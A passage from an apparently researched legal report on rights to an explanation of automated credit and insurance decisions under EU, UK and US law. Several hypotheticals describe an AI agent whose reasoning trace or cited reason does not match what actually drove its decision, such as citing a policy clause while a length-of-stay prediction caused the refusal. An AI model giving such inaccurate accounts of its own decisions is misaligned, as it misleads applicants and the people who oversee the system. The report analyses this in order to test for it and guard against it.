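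The Court gave more weight to the purpose of the right. It reasoned that people cannot effectively challenge an automated decision, or give their view of it, without understanding the reasons for it. It therefore held, largely as Selbst and Powles had argued, that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, and the person must be able to understand from it which of her data the controller used. The controller may not withhold an explanation because the system is complex. Unlike the CFPB's withdrawn circular on complex algorithms, this is an interpretation of a regulation in force.

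The Court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the automated process is enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. For profiling like this, it suggested that a national court could accept a statement of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. The agency also had to explain how it reached the assessment it had actually used, rather than the one that conflicted with it.

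The agency claimed trade secrecy, but a controller that does so must still submit the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. This judgment came more than five years after the first Austrian court had ruled in CK's favour.

### What the ruling means for a long reasoning trace

A lender might answer an applicant's request by sending her the agent's entire trace, 40 pages of calculations, policy excerpts and abandoned ideas. The CJEU's objection to describing every step applies equally to this response, although the court was not dealing with a language model. The applicant would have to find the reasons for her refusal in a document that was not written for her, and she would still not have a complete record of the steps.

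A one-paragraph summary of the reasoning would be easier to read than the full trace, but the Court also required an explanation of what was "actually applied", a test much like the one in the US commentary. If the applicant's debts caused the refusal and the trace omits them, neither the trace nor a summary of it meets this requirement. A rationale written after the decision could fail in the same way.

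The lender could instead describe its lending policy. In the invented case, the policy's three rules are the principles the lender told its agent to apply. If the agent overlooked two of them, or gave weight to something outside the policy, the policy would not accurately describe the principles the agent actually applied.

A fixed rule is much easier to explain. Suppose the rule engine refused the applicant because of her debts. The lender could write:

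*We compared the monthly debts on your credit report, $1,840, with your monthly income of $4,000. Your debts are 46% of your income, and we refuse applications above 43%. With the same income, you would have met this limit if your debts had been $1,720 a month or less.*

This identifies the data, the rule and the change that would have mattered, and the lender can check every statement against the action log. It also tells her more than a US notice has to. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the duty as enabling the person to understand which data the controller used and how. The press release is not binding, but its description is a fair reading of "procedure and principles".

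If the language model judged the file itself, a similar statement about her employment, such as "We would have approved your application if you had been in your job for 12 months", would be a prediction of what the agent would have decided. The lender could test the prediction by changing only the 8 months in the file to 12 and running the agent several times, since the model's output can vary between runs. If the agent kept refusing, the lender should not send her that sentence, even though the trace mentions only her employment.

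A rejected applicant might still have a right to see the trace, because Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data. In CK's case, the CJEU treated the credit profile the agency had generated about her as something she could ask to see. An agent's written assessment of an applicant's finances would probably count as well. But the right to a copy is separate from the right to an explanation, so a lender that hands over the trace still has to explain the decision.

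### Whether the person can check the explanation

The Vienna court worried that the right would be useless if controllers could give incorrect information undetected. It asked whether the explanation had to be detailed enough for CK to verify that the decision was based on it. The CJEU required the explanation to describe what the controller actually applied, but did not adopt the expert's list or otherwise give CK a way to test the explanation herself.

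It did point out that people can use their right of access to check that their data are correct. That would help the invented applicant if the returned payments were her bank's error. But confirming that her debts are $1,840 a month would not tell her whether they contributed to the refusal.

Some scholars doubted from the start that individual explanations would help much. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to information seems to give people control, but they lack the time or expertise to use it. They placed more hope in duties that apply to the whole system, such as assessing its risks before using it. More technical detail would not necessarily help the individual. Attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to a result, have limits, and a chart of those estimates can be as hard to use in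 contesting a decision as a formula. Kaminski replied to the sceptics in *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019) that the GDPR combines individual rights with oversight of the system, and that each supports the other.

CK's case gives both sides some support. Her request for an explanation exposed a false account that might otherwise have stayed hidden. But exposing it took a visible contradiction, an expert and years of litigation, over a contract worth €120 a year. Data protection authorities are better placed to investigate, because Article 58 lets them demand all the information they need from a controller. They could, for example, ask a lender to rerun its agent on altered files, which an applicant cannot do.

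### What data protection authorities have done

Two German authorities have fined financial firms for failing to explain automated refusals. In 2023 the Berlin authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a credit card application from a man with a good credit score and a regular high income. When he asked why, the bank gave him general information about its scoring method but would not say why it considered him a poor risk. In 2025 the Hamburg authority fined another financial company €492,000 because it did not adequately answer requests for reasons from several card applicants with good credit whom its software had rejected.

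Neither case was about a language model, but a firm using one could easily repeat both firms' mistake. The statement "our AI assistant reviews your income, commitments and account history" may be accurate for every applicant and still not explain why any one of them was refused.

The Hamburg authority addressed language models directly in a 2023 checklist for organisations that use chatbots. It advised that people should generally make any decision with legal effect, and that an organisation that leaves such a decision to the model must meet the conditions of Article 22. Where a chatbot only makes proposals, employees need real freedom to depart from them. The authority warned that time pressure and understaffing can lead people to adopt the output unchecked, and that the model's opacity adds to the risk.

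There is less guidance on how to explain a language model's decision. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, published an opinion on AI models in December 2024. It dealt mainly with whether developers may lawfully use personal data to build and run them, and it expressly excluded automated decision-making. For now, a firm has to apply the general standard in *Dun & Bradstreet* to its agent without a worked example from the regulators.

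### Two newer rights that also cover human decisions

A lender can avoid Article 22 by giving a human real influence over each decision. Two newer EU laws give people a right to an explanation even then.

Under the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, a consumer can request human intervention if the assessment of her creditworthiness involved automated processing of personal data. She can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. If the lender rejects her application, it must tell her without delay and disclose any use of automated processing. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

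Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to obtain from the deployer of an AI system "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that rely on the output of a system the Act lists as high-risk and that have legal or similarly significant effects which the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, or help public authorities decide who receives essential benefits. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

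| | GDPR, Article 15 | Consumer Credit Directive | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part played by software | Made the decision without meaningful human involvement | Helped to assess creditworthiness | Produced output on which the deployer based the decision |
| Main thing to explain | Procedure and principles actually applied | The assessment, with the logic and effect of the processing | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
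| Who must explain | The controller | The lender | The deployer |

If an officer refuses a loan after reading an agent's memo, the refusal would normally fall outside the first column but inside the second and third. The lender would then have to explain both what the agent contributed and what the officer made of it. If the trace is faithful, it might help explain the agent's contribution, but it was finished before the officer began reading, so the lender needs a separate record of the officer's reasons.

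Member states had until 20 November 2025 to write the Consumer Credit Directive into national law, and the new rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026. A consumer cannot usually enforce a directive directly against a private lender, so if her country is late, she may have to rely on the GDPR in the meantime. A lender that operates in several countries needs to check each national law.

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone the main rules for the listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Those rules are in Chapter III of the Act, which also defines high-risk systems, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. One could argue that the right already applies because the delay concerns a different chapter, or that it has no effect until the definition of high-risk systems applies. A lender that prepares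 explanations now avoids relying on the second argument.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new wording would list the conditions under which controllers may make solely automated decisions, rather than ban such decisions with exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also described the change as a shift away from prohibition. The amendment would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would help a lender that uses an AI agent to process applications its loan officers could have handled.

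National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem less keen. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early Council compromise appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes changes on AI training, sensitive data and cookies but does not mention Article 22. This is consistent with the earlier draft but does not prove that the final position leaves the article unchanged.

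The European Parliament must agree its position before the institutions can negotiate a final text. *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 news item from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that talks in the Parliament had paused because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The existing Article 22 and the CJEU's interpretation of it therefore still apply.

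### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions by solely automated means, that is, without meaningful human involvement. Tighter limits apply where they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. She can also still request meaningful information about the logic involved. UK courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet* into account but need not follow it, because the CJEU decided it after Brexit. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, wrote its guidance *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* with the Alan Turing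 Institute before the Act was passed. It recommends giving people the reasons for a decision in accessible, non-technical language, together with information such as what data the organisation used and whom to contact for a human review, so a raw trace would be a poor fit for this advice either way.

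## What must an insurer explain?

An insurer in Europe whose software rejects someone owes that person the same explanation under the GDPR as a lender would. Insurance law adds other duties, which depend on whether the insurer is underwriting (deciding whether to cover someone and at what price) or handling a claim (deciding whether to pay under an existing policy). Applicants usually have no right to be insured, so US underwriting laws concentrate on the information an insurer used against them. A policyholder has a contract, so an insurer that refuses a claim has to identify the policy terms that allow it to refuse.

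### When a credit report raises the price

Many US insurers use credit history to price car and home insurance, so they owe the same kind of FCRA notice as lenders. For insurance, adverse action includes denying or cancelling cover, increasing the charge, or making the cover less favourable.

In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court decided when a price counts as an increase. The insurer GEICO considered Ajene Edo's credit score when it offered him car insurance at more than its best rate. It sent him no notice because he would have received the same rate with a "neutral" score, one calculated without his credit history. Safeco, another insurer, sent no notices to new customers, reasoning that a first price cannot be an "increase".

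The Court rejected Safeco's theory but agreed with GEICO. It held that a higher price is "based in whole or in part on" a credit report only if the report was a necessary condition of the increase. For a new customer, the comparison is with the price she would get with a neutral credit score rather than a perfect one. Suppose an insurer quotes a driver $1,400. If it would have quoted her the same price with a neutral score, it doesn't have to notify her, even if an excellent score would have lowered the price to $1,100. If the neutral score would have lowered the price to $1,250, it must notify her.

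The majority feared that if insurers had to notify everyone who missed the best rate, people would treat the notices as junk mail. Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Ginsburg, thought that reviewing the report was enough, because what an insurer actually did mattered more than the price it might have set without the report. He also pointed out that insurers choose their own neutral score, and that if they set it low, many customers will never learn that their credit history is costing them money.

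The provision interpreted in *Safeco* also applies to lenders, so the ruling limits their duty too. When an agent's input includes a credit report, the firm must send a notice only if the outcome would have been different without the report. A firm that cannot tell whether the report changed the outcome is safer sending the notice.

GEICO could tell whether a credit score affected a customer's rate because its computer system assigned the rates, so it could replace the score with a neutral one and compare the results. An insurer that lets a language model choose the price would have to run the model several times with the credit data and several times without it. Reading the trace can't replace this test because the trace may omit the credit report even if it affected the price.

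### Specific reasons for an underwriting decision

The FCRA notice alerts a customer to the data but does not have to include the insurer's reasons. Some states separately require insurers to give reasons, under laws based on a model act from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of US state insurance regulators. A model act has no force until a state enacts it.

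NAIC's *Insurance Information and Privacy Protection Model Act* (2020), a draft revision of the older model, applies to decisions such as refusing or ending individually underwritten cover and offering life, health or disability insurance above standard rates. For property insurance, it also applies to charging more because of information that differs from what the applicant supplied. An agent that checks applications against outside databases could produce many decisions of this kind. For example, a driver might say she drives 8,000 miles a year, and the agent might find service records that suggest 14,000.

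States differ in what an insurer must send without being asked. Under the California Insurance Code, the insurer can either give the specific reasons in writing or tell the person that she may ask for them. New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Reasons for adverse underwriting decisions* (2023) offers the same choice and gives her 90 business days to ask. Minnesota Statutes' *Reasons for Adverse Underwriting Decisions* requires the reasons in the first notice. The insurer must also identify each item of personal information that supports the reasons, and its source, either in that notice or on request.

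An action log would help a Minnesota insurer identify the items of information and their sources, because it records which database returned the 14,000-mile figure. But if the real reason was the driver's postcode, the insurer could still cite the mileage and support it with a genuine service record.

Minnesota's statute also lets an insurer that relied on a health record refer the person to the exact date, page and line instead of stating the reason. If she knows of the condition but still cannot work out the reason, the insurer must state it. An insurer could instruct an agent to cite a page and line for every medical finding, so that employees could check them quickly. The statute also lets an insurer withhold certain information when it reasonably suspects fraud, provided it tells the person she can appeal to the state's insurance commissioner. It contains no similar exception for a vendor's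 trade secrets.

New York has a more demanding rule for decisions based on credit information. *Adverse action notification*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, requires the insurer to explain its reasons "in clear and specific language" within 30 days. The insurer must also describe up to four "primary influences" from the credit information. These must be factors that produced the decision, so an insurer cannot comply by choosing any four unfavourable entries from the report.

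Price rises on existing policies may get more attention. In 2023 the National Council of Insurance Legislators, a group of state lawmakers, adopted a model act on changes to car and home policies. InsuranceNewsNet's *NCOIL Adopts Insurance Underwriting Transparency Model Act* (2023) reported that the act concerns the principal factors behind cancellations, non-renewals and premium increases of more than 10%.

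### Refusing a claim

NAIC's *Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act* (1997), another model law, makes it an unfair practice not to promptly give "a reasonable and accurate explanation of the basis" for denying a claim or offering a compromise. Most states have adopted a version of it, according to Claims Journal (2011). California's statute requires the insurer to reasonably explain the basis for its decision in the policy and how that basis relates to the facts or the law. An insurer that refuses to pay for water damage therefore has to connect an exclusion, such as one for slow leaks, to evidence that this leak was slow.

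"Basis" could mean the ground that justifies the denial or whatever led the insurer to deny the claim. The two are often the same with a human adjuster, who looks for an exclusion and denies the claim on finding one. An agent might deny the claim because of something else in the file and then cite an exclusion that happens to apply.

The NAIC act also has limited force. A bad explanation breaches it only if the insurer acted flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the law, or often enough to indicate a general business practice. Policyholders cannot sue under the act, although many states allow other claims, such as bad faith. The state's insurance commissioner can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation and $100,000 in total, with higher limits for flagrant conduct.

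The frequency test could matter more once insurers use agents. An adjuster who misstates the reason for one denial has probably not established a business practice, but if an agent makes the same mistake in 5,000 letters, the regulator has much better evidence of one.

California's regulations go further. Property Insurance Coverage Law's *Know the Regs to Use the Regs* quotes the rule that an insurer denying a policyholder's claim must send "a statement listing all bases for such rejection or denial". While a US lender has to give only its principal reasons, a Californian insurer that refuses a claim on three grounds must list all three, even if one would have been enough to justify the refusal.

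The California Department of Insurance's *Requirement for Insurers to Specify Policy or Contract Provisions* (2012) reminded health insurers to name the contract provision that excludes the treatment. They must also support each reason with the facts and law "known at that time by the insurer". A rationale produced after the decision may not meet this requirement. If an agent finds a new exclusion while rereading the file three months later, the insurer cannot assume that it knew of that basis when it refused the claim.

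### Workplace health and disability plans

Many Americans get health or disability cover through a private-sector employer, and the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) governs most of these plans. The Act's basic requirement is that a plan must give the specific reasons for a denial "in a manner calculated to be understood by the participant", as quoted by the Employee Benefits Security Administration, which issues the rules.

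The detailed claims rule, 29 CFR 2560.503-1, requires the notice to give the specific reasons for the decision and refer to the plan provisions on which it is based. The notice must also describe any further material the person needs to supply and explain how to appeal.

If a health plan relied on an internal rule, guideline or protocol, it must provide that rule or offer a free copy. When the plan refuses treatment as medically unnecessary or experimental, it must explain the scientific or clinical judgement, applying the plan's terms to the patient's medical circumstances, or offer to provide that explanation for free. A letter that gives only "not medically necessary" and a clause number doesn't meet this second requirement, because it neither explains the judgement nor offers to explain it.

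Plans that use AI agents may have more internal rules than their administrators realise. An instruction to question any hospital stay longer than a vendor's estimate, for example, works much like a protocol. A plan that relied on this instruction to refuse care would have difficulty explaining why it had neither disclosed the instruction nor offered to provide it, even though the instruction was in a prompt rather than a manual.

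Disability plans must also explain why they disagreed with the professionals who treated the claimant, with any experts the plan consulted, and with any Social Security Administration disability finding she submitted. An agent's trace could contain this explanation, but the plan would still need evidence that the agent actually disagreed for those reasons.

ERISA also gives claimants an unusually broad right to documents. On request, the plan must provide free copies of everything relevant to the claim. "Relevant" includes any record "submitted, considered, or generated in the course of making the benefit determination", whether or not the plan relied on it. The Department of Labor wrote that definition long before language models existed, but it naturally describes a reasoning trace and would also cover an agent's memo and probably its action log. A plan might therefore have to hand over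 a trace that contradicts its denial letter.

The appeal rules limit what an agent can do after a denial. A health plan must give the appeal to someone who neither made the first decision nor reports to the person who did, and the reviewer may not defer to that decision. If the denial involved medical judgement, the reviewer must consult a suitably qualified health professional who took no part in it. A plan could technically meet the first requirement by giving the same agent's memo to a new employee, but an employee who simply accepted the memo would not be reviewing the claim independently.

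Before a disability plan refuses an appeal for a new reason, it must send the claimant that reason and give her time to respond. If the agent finds a better argument, the plan cannot wait until the final letter to disclose it. If a plan fails to follow the claims procedure, the claimant can generally go to court without completing its appeals.

### Medicare Advantage and prior authorisation

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare benefits, mainly to people aged 65 and over. Their denial notices must state specific reasons in understandable language. Under 42 CFR 422.101, a plan must also decide whether care is medically necessary based on each patient's circumstances, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or another qualified health professional must review the case before the plan denies care as medically unnecessary.

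In February 2024, the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) sent plans guidance on how these rules apply to algorithms. It said that plans may use software to help make coverage decisions, but may not end a patient's nursing care solely because an algorithm predicted that she would be ready to leave. A plan must assess her actual condition before it stops paying.

Patients who appeal the end of such care are entitled to a fuller explanation than the first notice gave. The plan must explain in detail why it no longer covers the service, identify the coverage rule, and give enough facts about the patient to show how the rule applies to her. "Patients with your diagnosis usually go home after 16 days" would not be enough, because it describes other patients.

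Since 1 January 2026, another CMS rule has required Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid and several other government-regulated programmes to give doctors a specific reason when they refuse prior authorisation (advance approval of treatment). The rule does not cover drugs. Medicare Advantage plans must now decide standard requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours. These shorter deadlines make automated drafting more attractive and leave less time to check the drafts.

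CMS also proposed safeguards for AI in Medicare Advantage but left them out of its final rule for 2026. Insurers still have general duties to assess each patient individually and give specific reasons for a denial.

### What regulators have written about AI

The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023, and about half the states have since issued versions of it. The bulletin restates that decisions made with AI must comply with existing insurance law, including the law on unfair claims practices. Under the bulletin, insurers should notify consumers that they use AI and provide "appropriate levels of information" for the stage of the insurance process, a much less precise standard than ERISA's list. To address vendors' secrecy, the bulletin calls for insurers to seek contract terms that give them audit rights and require vendors to cooperate with regulators.

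The NAIC's work in 2026 has focused on examining insurers. Regulators in 12 states began testing an evaluation tool in March (Coverager, *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook*, 2026). The NAIC renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement and planned two rounds of public comment after the pilot, aiming to adopt the final version at its Fall National Meeting (NAIC, *Meeting Summary Report*, 2026). The supplement should help examiners find out how an insurer governs its models, but it doesn't give a refused policyholder a new right to reasons. A model law might, and regulators discussed the next steps towards one in September 2025 (NAIC, *Meeting Summary Report*, 2025).

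New York's insurance regulator has taken a firmer position. Its Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024 covers underwriting and pricing, while the NAIC bulletin also covers claims (Tam and Potesky, *AI in Insurance Update*, 2024). The regulator expects insurers to detail all the information behind an adverse decision, including its specific source. An insurer may not excuse a vague reason by saying that the vendor's algorithm is proprietary. According to Mayer Brown (2024), insurers also have 15 days to tell an applicant why they cannot underwrite her using AI or external data.

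A New York insurer that buys an agent from a vendor may be unable to give reasons it can defend if the contract gives it only a summary of the model's reasoning and no right to test the model. The regulator would hold the insurer responsible, not the vendor.

Several states have instead limited what AI may decide in health insurance. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or other competent health professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An AI tool may assist but must use the patient's own history and circumstances, not just group data. Texas went further in 2025 and barred firms that review treatment requests from using automated systems to make adverse determinations, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to personally review each medical-necessity denial.

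These laws change whose reasons the patient should receive. If a physician must make the decision, the letter has to reflect the physician's judgement, and the agent's trace is at most a record of advice. The laws also have a large gap, because states generally can't apply their insurance laws to plans in which employers pay workers' health claims from their own funds. ERISA still applies to those plans.

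In Europe, EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) advises national supervisors on how existing insurance law applies to AI. It excludes systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that price life and health insurance for individuals. It therefore matters most for car and home insurance and for claims handling.

When a decision materially affects a customer and she asks about it, EIOPA expects the insurer to clarify "the influence of the AI system on the decision" in simple, clear and non-technical language. Even a perfect description of the insurer's claims policy would not meet this expectation if it left out what the AI contributed.

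But EIOPA also accepts that, for some systems that process text or images, it is "not possible to comprehensively explain how a certain output was obtained". If no suitable alternative exists, the insurer can compensate with measures such as better data governance or human oversight. It can likewise use contract clauses, external audits and its own testing when a vendor claims intellectual property. The opinion creates no new requirements and does not override the GDPR. Even with good oversight, an insurer that refuses a claim by solely automated means must still explain the procedure and principles it actually applied.

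### The lawsuits against UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna

Patients have sued three large US health insurers over denials that they attribute to algorithms. In each case, the patients allege that the insurer did not make decisions the way it said it did, though none of the cases is about a language model's reasoning trace.

| Insurer and court | System | Main allegation | Ruling in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
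| UnitedHealth, Minnesota | nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care | The estimate replaced doctors' judgement | Contract and good-faith claims could proceed; the court dismissed five others |
| Humana, Kentucky | nH Predict | The same | The case could proceed in part |
| Cigna, California | PxDx, which compares a procedure with a list of approved diagnoses | Doctors approved denials in batches without opening patients' files | Part of the ERISA claims could proceed |

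The UnitedHealth and Humana cases concern Medicare Advantage patients who needed nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that when patients or their doctors asked for the nH Predict report, employees refused because it was proprietary. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

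The same complaint alleges that patients won more than 90% of the appeals against these denials. But it also alleges that very few patients appeal. Those who do may have unusually strong cases, so the figure cannot show that 90% of all the denials were wrong. It also cannot show that the algorithm caused them.

The Cigna case followed reporting by ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, that Cigna's doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna refused patients' claims on grounds of medical necessity, which suggested that someone had made a medical judgement about them. Cigna says that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it speeds up payment.

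The courts let these claims continue largely because of what the insurers had promised about who would decide. UnitedHealth's policy documents described decisions by clinical staff and physicians, so the Minnesota judge could consider whether the company had kept its promise. The Cigna dispute was over whether an algorithm could do work that the plan assigned to a medical director. On this theory, an insurer can breach its contract even if the medical reason in its letter was correct.

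Those rulings decided only which claims could go forward. All three cases stayed in the trial courts, and none of the rulings found that an algorithm caused a particular denial or that a stated reason was false.

### A denial letter that cites the right clause

A hypothetical patient in California is in a rehabilitation hospital after breaking her hip, and her doctor requests ten more days. Her employer buys its health plan from an insurer. Clause 7.2 of the plan covers inpatient rehabilitation only while a patient needs therapy at least five days a week. Her notes show that she needs it three days a week.

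The insurer's agent recommends refusal, and an employee approves the letter without reading the file. The letter cites clause 7.2 and quotes the notes accurately. But the agent also had a vendor's prediction that similar patients go home after 16 days, and this patient has stayed for 17. When the insurer later tests the agent, it recommends refusal in nine of ten runs with the prediction and two of ten without it. The clause justifies the refusal, but the prediction strongly affected the agent's recommendation.

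| Duty | Does the letter meet it? |
|---|---|
| Name the contract provision (California) | Yes |
| Give specific reasons and the plan provisions on which the decision is based (ERISA) | In form, yes; doubtful if "based" refers to what led to the refusal |
| Disclose or offer any internal criterion relied on (ERISA) | No, if the 16-day prediction worked as one |
| Explain the clinical judgement or offer to (ERISA) | In form, yes, but no clinician made the judgement |
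| Give a reasonable and accurate explanation (NAIC model) | Reasonable, but of doubtful accuracy; one such letter would rarely be an unfair practice |
| Have a health professional decide medical necessity (California) | No; better wording cannot cure this |

If the patient asks for the documents in her claim, ERISA would require the insurer to give her the prediction, because the agent considered it, and the trace, because the agent generated it. She would then have grounds to argue that the insurer had used an undisclosed 16-day limit. She still might not get the ten days, because a physician who reviewed the appeal properly could refuse them under clause 7.2. But the tests also suggest that when the agent has no prediction for patients, it often approves them even if they do not meet the clause, so the insurer would have to explain why it enforced the clause against her.

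If she were in a Medicare Advantage plan instead, the insurer would need evidence that someone had assessed her own condition, because CMS does not allow a plan to end care based on a predicted length of stay alone. The accurate quotation from her notes would not provide that evidence, because the agent could have added it after making the decision based on the prediction.

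## What do Colorado and California require from January 2027?

US lenders and insurers must give people reasons for adverse decisions, whether or not they used software. From 1 January 2027, Colorado and California will add duties that apply when an automated system takes part in a decision. Both states call such a system automated decision-making technology (ADMT) but define it differently, so Colorado's law may cover an agent that California's does not.

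Colorado's governor signed the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026. The new act relies mainly on disclosure and replaced a 2024 act that never took effect. The 2024 act would have required firms to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and assess their systems every year, according to GLACIS's *US state AI laws · Colorado* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide.

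### When a system "materially influences" a decision

The act covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, health care, and essential public benefits. Its duties apply when a system's output "materially influences" such a decision, which excludes trivial and clerical uses. The output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending.

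Colorado's act can therefore cover an agent even if a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer refuses an application after reading an agent's memo that recommends refusal, the lender will probably owe the applicant a notice under the act. The act excludes systems that only summarise or organise information for human review, as long as they produce no recommendation, score or other inference that materially influences the decision. A lender might try to use this exclusion by deleting the recommendation from the memo, but the memo can still sway the officer just as much if it omits, for example, the applicant's explanation for returned payments.

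The act lets the Attorney General adopt rules on how to identify material influence. The Attorney General's office, the Colorado Department of Law, sought comments on two possible standards, according to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots*. In its interim draft of 6 October, the department chose the one that presumes material influence if the decision-maker reviewed an output about the individual and the outcome was consistent with it. A deployer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that it had consistently applied a hard cut-off or that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial information.

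Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. It would apply even when a well-trained officer reaches the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds. The objection has some merit, because the act requires the output to affect the outcome. But the applicant cannot see how the officer decided, while the lender can keep evidence of it, for example by having officers record a provisional decision before they open the agent's memo.

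### The notice after an adverse outcome

A deployer must tell people that it uses a covered system before using it to influence a decision about them. It can do this with a prominent public notice, such as a link on the application page.

If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send her a fuller notice. In it, the deployer must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language and explain her rights to correct data and request human review. The deployer must also tell her how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. Worse prices or terms can trigger the same duty if they are likely to materially limit her access to the service.

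The act does not expressly require the deployer to give its reasons. In the invented case, the lender could write: "We refused your application for a $15,000 loan. An AI agent reviewed your file and made this decision." This notice describes the decision and the agent's role, but the applicant would not learn whether her debts, her employment or her returned payments had counted against her. The legislature left the details of the notice to the Attorney General's rules, which are meant to ensure that consumers receive "meaningful and understandable information".

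A deployer does not have to disclose trade secrets in the notice, but must tell the consumer if it withholds information for this reason. The act also protects the confidentiality of legally required fraud-prevention and anti-money-laundering programmes.

### Correction and human review

After an adverse outcome, a consumer can ask how to obtain the personal data used in the decision and correct factual errors. She cannot demand corrections to opinions, predictions or scores. If the invented applicant's bank had returned her payments by mistake, she could have that record corrected, but not the agent's conclusion that she was a poor risk.

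She can also request "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output". A deployer therefore needs to know those factors even if it doesn't have to put them in the notice.

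If the lender gave the reviewer only the agent's reasoning trace, the reviewer would learn about the eight months in the job, but not about any influence the debts had on the refusal. A reviewer who then read the payslips and bank statements might confirm the refusal because of the debts. The reviewer could honestly give the debts as the reason for confirming the decision, but that would not explain the agent's refusal.

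The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would have required the deployer to complete the review and give the reviewer's reasons within 45 days. It would also have banned automated systems from assisting the review.

In one of the draft's examples, a shop's software rejects a customer for a store credit card. The reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the threshold, so no further review is needed. That makes sense for a fixed threshold, but it is much harder to say whether a language model "worked properly" when it rejected someone after weighing several parts of her file.

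### Creditors that already send federal notices

A lender that sends the federal notices required by the ECOA and, where applicable, the FCRA need not send a separate Colorado notice. But the act allows this only if the federal notice also meets Colorado's requirements, which an ordinary one would not, because it doesn't explain the rights to correction and human review. The invented lender could add a paragraph such as:

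*An AI agent reviewed your application and made this decision. Follow this link to see which system we used and what data it considered, to correct that data, or to ask for a person to review the decision.*

The August draft was slightly more lenient about the contents. It allowed a federal notice to omit a description of the agent's role if the notice included the instructions and rights and the lender sent it within 30 days of the decision. The act itself appears to let creditors add a brief statement that they used a covered system, and including one would be safer.

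This arrangement could also give Colorado a reason to check whether the notices creditors send under federal law are true. A creditor is excused from sending a separate state notice only if it complies with the federal laws, and a notice with a false principal reason does not comply with Regulation B. The Attorney General could argue that a creditor that sent such a notice also failed to give the notice Colorado requires. That might matter now that the CFPB has cut back enforcement.

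Insurers have a broader exemption. An insurer subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms and external consumer data counts as complying with the new act in its insurance business. Organisations subject to the federal health privacy law HIPAA, including health plans, are also exempt from most of the act. Neither exemption covers decisions about jobs.

### From the August draft to the adopted rules

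The Attorney General had to adopt rules on the notice and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. The department published its first full draft on 11 August, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, and held a public hearing on 26 October.

The August draft went well beyond the act by requiring the deployer to describe the principal reasons for the adverse outcome "with specificity". Citing internal standards or policies would not have been enough. The deployer would have had to identify any inference behind a reason, along with the data used to make it, and disclose any factor that triggered an automatic denial. The consumer would also have been entitled to any score on which a reason was based.

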